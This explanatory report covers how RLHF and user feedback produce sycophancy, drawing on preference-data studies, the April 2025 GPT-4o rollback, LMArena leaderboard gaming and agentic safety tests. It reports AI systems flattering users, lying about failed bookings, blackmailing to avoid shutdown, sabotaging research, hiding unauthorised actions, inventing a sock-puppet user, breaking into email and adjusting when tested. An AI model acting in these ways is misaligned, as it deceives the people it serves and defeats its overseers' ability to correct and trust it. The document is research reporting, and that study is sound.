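RLHF can turn a slight bias in the labels into a strong tendency in the model, in either direction. In an invented example, the starting model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and labellers prefer any agreeing answer to any correction 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(2), or 7.4, and the trained model agrees 65% of the time. If labellers had instead preferred corrections by the same margin, agreement would have fallen to about 3%.

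The condition depends on exponentials, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with the user above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. A model wrote 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each question, and the reward models scored them. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-n sampling made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest, as the theory predicts. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised version.

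To see whether people's choices reward agreement, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how far answers agreed with users in three sets of human comparisons. They also separated users' valid claims from invalid ones, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. Each number below is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

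| User's claim | Anthropic's assistant data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested claims about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, people preferred agreement only weakly, and often where the user was right. The large exception is Chatbot Arena's voters, who write the prompts themselves and favoured agreement most on the invalid claims in the last row. Shapira and colleagues suspect that bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because people favour answers that share their own misconceptions. They haven't tested this, and Community Alignment differs from Chatbot Arena in other ways too. For example, it samples people in five countries to study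 differences in values.

A reward model could also learn the wrong rule from good labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in the data are right, people may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the model to favor agreement in general.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) offers the strongest evidence against treating preference training as the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three openly documented models at each stage of training. The table gives sycophancy rates, in percent, just before and just after preference training.

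| Model | Abandons a correct answer, before | After | Sides with the user's opinion, before | After | Flatters in personal advice, before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SmolLM3 (3 billion) | 53.4 | 48.0 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 60.5 | 63.8 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 (8 billion) | 50.9 | 45.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference training raised the rate in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models were already highly sycophantic after being trained to imitate example answers. OLMo 3's largest increase in siding with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check.

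These models are small, and their developers used direct preference optimisation or a variant of it, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning against a reward model. Yang and colleagues also note that stronger models wrote many of the example answers. Those models had been through preference training themselves, so human preferences may have shaped the examples.

These findings can be reconciled, because average sycophancy can stay almost the same if optimisation increases it on some questions and reduces it on others. RLHF can amplify a bias in the labels, but it doesn't always, and a good deal of sycophancy is present before RLHF begins.

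### Simulated users who reward the wrong thing

Developers can also train on users' reactions, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the risks with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Language models played the users and rated each conversation. The chatbot, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, learned from the best- and worst-rated conversations before trying again.

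In one scenario, a user asks the chatbot to book a trip and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give poor ratings when told about it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of their trips.

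In another scenario, users tell a chatbot therapist that they want to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Only susceptible users give high ratings for encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else suitable advice. A developer relying on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity would have missed the problem, because the chatbot's scores were no different from the original model's.

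The simulation doesn't show how many real users are susceptible or how often a chatbot would learn to target them. The researchers chose how the susceptible users would rate the chatbot, and the prompts described those users as gullible or too dependent on it. Real users may give weaker clues or reward encouragement less consistently. Williams and colleagues report that the targeting also occurred when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible, and they argue that a small minority of susceptible users would be enough to produce it. They ran no trial with real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. Their experiments are still good evidence that a chatbot trained this way will exploit susceptible users if it can identify them.

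### Advice that people liked

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people react to flattering advice. Across two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves as someone whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour.

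People who got the endorsing replies rated their quality 9% to 15% higher. In the imagined disputes, they were also 62% and 43% more convinced that they were in the right, and 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the real disputes, they were 25% more convinced and 10% less willing. Telling participants that an AI had written the advice lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its influence on them.

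This standard is weaker than an answer key. A forum's verdict is an opinion, though a widely shared one, and no outsider had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts. The comparison also lacked a neutral reply, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

Someone who rates advice straight after reading it may reward the reply that leaves them less willing to make amends. The researchers found this incentive in the ratings but didn't train a model on them.

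### Easier judgements, more time and AI help

Approval matches correctness best when a mistake is visible in the answer or easy to check. When Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to look for different kinds of error, they scored 0.94 for spotting unjustified refusals and 0.64 for spotting factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers inserted an answer to a different request, people marked it down more than 97% of the time.

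Raters also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although the facts in them hadn't changed, so an obvious flaw had affected their judgement of factuality. Factual errors lowered overall quality ratings much less than refusals did, so raters may not penalise an error heavily even when they could have found it.

Approval is therefore a reasonable guide to whether an assistant has answered the request, kept to the required format or avoided a well-known misconception. It can also show whether a short summary is accurate if trained labellers have the source, as in OpenAI's 2020 study. It is a poor guide when the rater has three minutes to check an argument about a long text, when a program fails only on unusual inputs, or when the user can't see what the assistant did.

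Giving labellers more time may help, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the task-specific reward for the reading task came from people with no time limit, yet it raised the later evaluators' error rate more than the Chatbot Arena reward did. Those evaluators all had three minutes, so we can't tell from the experiment how many mistakes they would have caught with more time.

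Wen and colleagues also recommend having AI models help the raters, for example by breaking a task into parts, writing test cases, criticising an answer or debating it. They noted in 2024 that most studies of such help hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. These errors matter most here, because a helper that finds ordinary mistakes could still miss the ones that remain after training for approval. A helper trained on similar preferences might even accept the same wrong answers.

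A reward model's judgments can be improved somewhat without asking more of the raters. Sharma and colleagues placed a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Claude 2's reward model then picked truthful replies more often, though it still did much worse than a judge with access to the correct answers.

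## What deployed chat systems have shown

Laboratory tests of approval last minutes and cover questions that researchers chose, while people use a deployed assistant for months and ask their own questions, sometimes with a great deal at stake. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in April 2025. At that scale, a fault that affects one user in 10,000 each week reaches 50,000 people, far more than a laboratory study could recruit.

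Deployment has no comparison group, however, because no company gives half its users the same assistant without RLHF. Companies do test new versions on some of their users, but the old version has usually had preference training too, and they seldom publish the results.

### Useful, but for which reason?

Hundreds of millions of people voluntarily keep using chat assistants, which is good evidence that the assistants are useful. In one way it is better evidence than a rater's judgment, because users find out later whether a recipe worked or their code ran. It is weaker evidence that the answers are true or good for the user, since people also return to things that flatter them.

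Mass use doesn't show how much of chat systems' usefulness comes from RLHF. OpenAI offered InstructGPT to its customers for most of 2022, but mass use came only with ChatGPT, which was free and had a chat window. The underlying models have also become far more capable since then.

Training now also combines several methods. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. A model first learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or by existing models. Reinforcement learning then combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Each update merges many small changes that staff have tested separately. Because so many things shape the model, even OpenAI would struggle to say how much human preferences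 contributed to ChatGPT's success.

Imitation can carry traits from one model to the next without any preference training. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unusual traits in a version of Google's Gemini trained only through the imitation stage. Two of them, confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test, came largely from the model that had written the example answers. For small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the trait, while deleting the prompts didn't. A user who saw one of these traits in a finished product might easily blame RLHF. The model that wrote the answers may itself have been through RLHF, though, so RLHF could still be the original source.

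The controlled InstructGPT experiment is better evidence of what RLHF adds than ChatGPT's later growth. Deployment is more useful for finding faults, especially when a company changes a model, sees it behave worse and reverses the change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

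In its first account, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, published on 2 May, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside ChatGPT's answers. The update had also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

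A small example shows how this can happen without any change in the main signal. The numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published its own. Suppose the total reward is

total = (1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score

where w is the weight given to the thumbs data.

| Answer | Main score | Thumbs score | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 0.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
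| Flattering | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The honest answer has the higher main score at every weight, but the flattering answer has the higher total score once w exceeds one third. If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1, the best policy writes the honest answer 2.2 times as often as the flattering one at the lower weight. At the higher weight, it writes the flattering answer 1.5 times as often.

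Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also differ from the comparisons used to train InstructGPT. Users rate a single answer, usually without seeing an alternative, and they are rating an answer that may flatter them. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since it may mean only that the user enjoyed the answer.

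Before the launch, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault, because such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the model had been trained to earn more approval.

Some of the OpenAI staff who try out each new model by hand reported that GPT-4o's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were thinking mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company went with its quantitative results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

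OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can now block a launch, even when user trials look good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the checks before release.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight, and some users can volunteer to try new versions early.
- Training gives heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and users get more control over the assistant's personality.
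- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The rollback is strong evidence that the update caused the problem, because the same public used both versions within a few days. It is much weaker evidence that the thumbs data in particular was responsible, since the rollback reversed all the changes at once. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and released no experiment that separates the effects of the changes. It also reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

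The episode shows that a careful developer can run a large set of tests and still miss a fault that becomes obvious within days of release. Researchers had published ways of measuring sycophancy by 2023, so OpenAI could have tested for it. The public noticed quickly because flattery is visible to the person receiving it. A false report that a booking had gone through, like those in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, might take weeks to come to light.

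### How sycophantic are assistants in 2026?

Anthropic later measured sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in May 2026. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

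These figures come from real use, which the controlled studies of sycophancy couldn't measure. The rate varies by subject, and on relationships it is nearly three times the overall rate. On that same subject, Cheng and colleagues found that an endorsing reply makes people less willing to apologise.

The figures don't show whether assistants have improved since 2025, because that would require applying the same classifier to similar conversations with older models. A classifier can also misjudge individual cases, particularly on spirituality, where it may be unclear whether a respectful reply to someone's belief is sycophantic or just polite. A rate for Claude can't be compared with the GPT-4o episode because OpenAI gave no rate for it.

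### Competing for votes

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, shows more publicly what happens when developers aim for people's preferences. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models whose names the site hides. The visitor picks the better answer, and the site turns the votes into Elo-style ratings of whole systems. A system with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

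Visitors to the site don't know which company made an answer, so a famous name can't sway them, and they write their own prompts, so developers can't simply memorise the test. But the site attracts particular kinds of people and questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a resulting risk that models overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard.

Formatting was one such influence, and in 2024 the site's operators introduced a correction for style. It works like the length corrections for summaries and AlpacaEval, but also covers headings, lists and bold type. The correction lowered the rankings of some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers, such as GPT-4o mini, and raised the ranking of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It can overcorrect, because a list is sometimes the clearest way to answer. It also adjusts only for features that a program can count,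 so it would not remove any advantage gained from a flattering tone.

In April 2025, the month of the GPT-4o update, Meta released Llama 4 and advertised a rating near the top of the leaderboard. That rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was different from the model people could download. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. When they added the downloadable version, it ranked far lower.

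Because the two versions came from the same company at the same time, comparing them is about as close to an experiment as the leaderboard gets. The comparison suggests that a developer can gain many places by tuning a model for what voters like. We can't tell from the votes whether the tuned version was also more accurate. In an earlier controlled test, Wen and colleagues found that training a model with a reward learned from votes on this site made its wrong answers more convincing without making it much more accurate.

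Developers can also gain by choosing among finished models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) criticised the site for letting some large companies test many private versions and publish only the best result, and for giving those companies more of the data from its votes. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance errors in each rating have a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-rated version will on average appear about 15 points better than it is. If the versions' real popularity also varies, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the top-rated version will on average be about 28 points more popular than the average one, and most of its apparent lead will be real.

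That second case is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. The winner is more popular with the voters, but whether it is also better depends on what voters reward. LMArena responded to criticism by saying that any developer may submit models for testing before release, and that it isn't treating a company unfairly if a competitor chooses to submit more. It also said the testing helps developers find out which version its users prefer. This response addresses the complaint about access better than the one about measurement, because a rating picked from many attempts means something different from a rating on the first attempt.

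Singh and colleagues suggested, without accusing the organisers of bad faith, that the problems had built up through successive design choices and concessions to large providers. They also suggested that reasonable changes could restore trust in the rankings.

### When the assistant starts to act

Users who give a thumbs up or down, or vote between responses, are judging text an assistant has written. An agent also sends emails, runs programs and changes files, often with nobody watching each step. Even thousands of comparisons between polite refusals don't show what an agent should do when it finds a compromising email.

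Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude 4. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that place a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong. In the best-known test, an AI agent working for an organisation learns from emails that someone is about to shut it down and that the same person is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed this person. At the time, the great majority of the training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat-based RLHF, with no examples of an agent using tools. Anthropic's researchers say this had been enough for models used mostly for chat.

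The misbehaviour had three possible explanations. RLHF might have rewarded it by mistake, training for other abilities might have caused it, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with what it had learned from web text, including science fiction about rogue AIs. The researchers favour the third. Further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness reduced the misbehaviour, even in a model without any of their new methods. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a different name, as if part of its training applied only to a character called Claude.

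They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different kinds of written examples. The table gives its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with explicit ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
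| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

For the second row, the researchers used another language model to check that every example showed the assistant resisting. When they instead selected examples by their scores from the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, the result was even worse. They think this reward model, like Claude, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations. The comparison is slightly unfair to the reward model, because the other model had instructions about exactly what to look for. But the result fits the earlier findings from Atari and the Playhouse, where learned rewards were unreliable for behaviour unlike anything people had judged.

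The last row is surprising because its examples look nothing like the tests. In them, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document setting out how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, barely lower than with no additional training.

Training on examples close to the tests can hide a problem instead of solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on imitations of the tests and hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of such documents persisted after later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to chat exercises also made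 behaviour on the tests improve faster, even though the tools were of no use for the request.

Human preferences played a part in the training that failed to carry over, but hardly any in the repairs. People wrote the constitution, but models wrote the stories, documents and advice. Even the original training probably wasn't purely human feedback, because Anthropic had used AI judgements of harmlessness since *Constitutional AI*. That training failed to carry over because it relied on judgements of one kind of behaviour to govern another. Human comparisons might still have worked, since nobody tried collecting a large set of comparisons of agents' actions, and the Playhouse work succeeded with that kind of data.

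Kutasov and colleagues caution that a score of zero on these tests, which Claude Opus 4.5 achieved, doesn't rule out harmful actions in situations the tests don't cover. They also say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit errors in its rewards if its training encouraged that.

Later events justify the caution. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have since attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey, who studies the internals of neural networks at Anthropic, also writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is less encouraging than *Teaching Claude Why*, but the two are compatible, because some kinds of training carried over surprisingly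 well and the company still can't reliably predict which will.

Lindsey's team addresses this by examining a model's internal activity instead of using human preferences. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a person or another model to read. This also matters for RLHF because people can only judge what they can see.

### A temporary patch or a repairable method

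Paul Christiano, the first-named researcher on the 2017 Atari and robot work, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people who want to stop them are as powerless as a private citizen would be against the US military. Days later he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

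Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a temporary band-aid. They argue that training rewards a model for scoring well, which is different from wanting to help. The two mostly go together in weak models, but a more capable model can find more ways to score well without helping, and the people judging it are less able to tell.

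Christiano gave the example of a Claude agent in a safety test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. When the project's maintainers got in its way, it hid what it had done, invented a second user to argue that the request was reasonable, and broke into a maintainer's email. In another lecture, he said that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, good test results are weaker evidence than they seem.

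The experiments on human feedback support the first half of this argument. They show that learned rewards differ from what people want, and that harder optimisation leads models to exploit those differences. But they aren't enough to estimate the probability of takeover. Christiano's forecast also depends on how fast AI is improving, which the history of RLHF doesn't settle. He gives perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. The GitHub case doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because an agent like that has also been trained to complete difficult tasks.

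Other researchers see such failures as problems that developers can find and fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known faults, including sycophancy and deception. Each method had about half an hour of training on one processor. The best methods greatly reduced the faults while mostly preserving the model's abilities. They also worked on tests the agents hadn't been optimising for and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, produced weaker methods.

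A result like this suggests that OpenAI could have dealt with sycophancy before launch if it had been measuring it in April 2025. But Chen and colleagues chose the ten faults because they all had public tests. They contrast these faults with tasks where a person's flawed judgement decides whether a repair has worked and errors can go undetected. Christiano worries mainly about those tasks, so success on the ten faults does little to address his concern.

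Several researchers think well of current models but still have serious concerns. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, Owain Evans counts today's helpful chatbots as a success for existing methods, but considers them far too unreliable for much higher-stakes decisions.

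In Evans's example, users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates to those who mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not to those who mentioned Google or OpenAI. Researchers found this by asking the same question with different companies' names. Rating answers one at a time would not have revealed it, because each estimate looks reasonable by itself.
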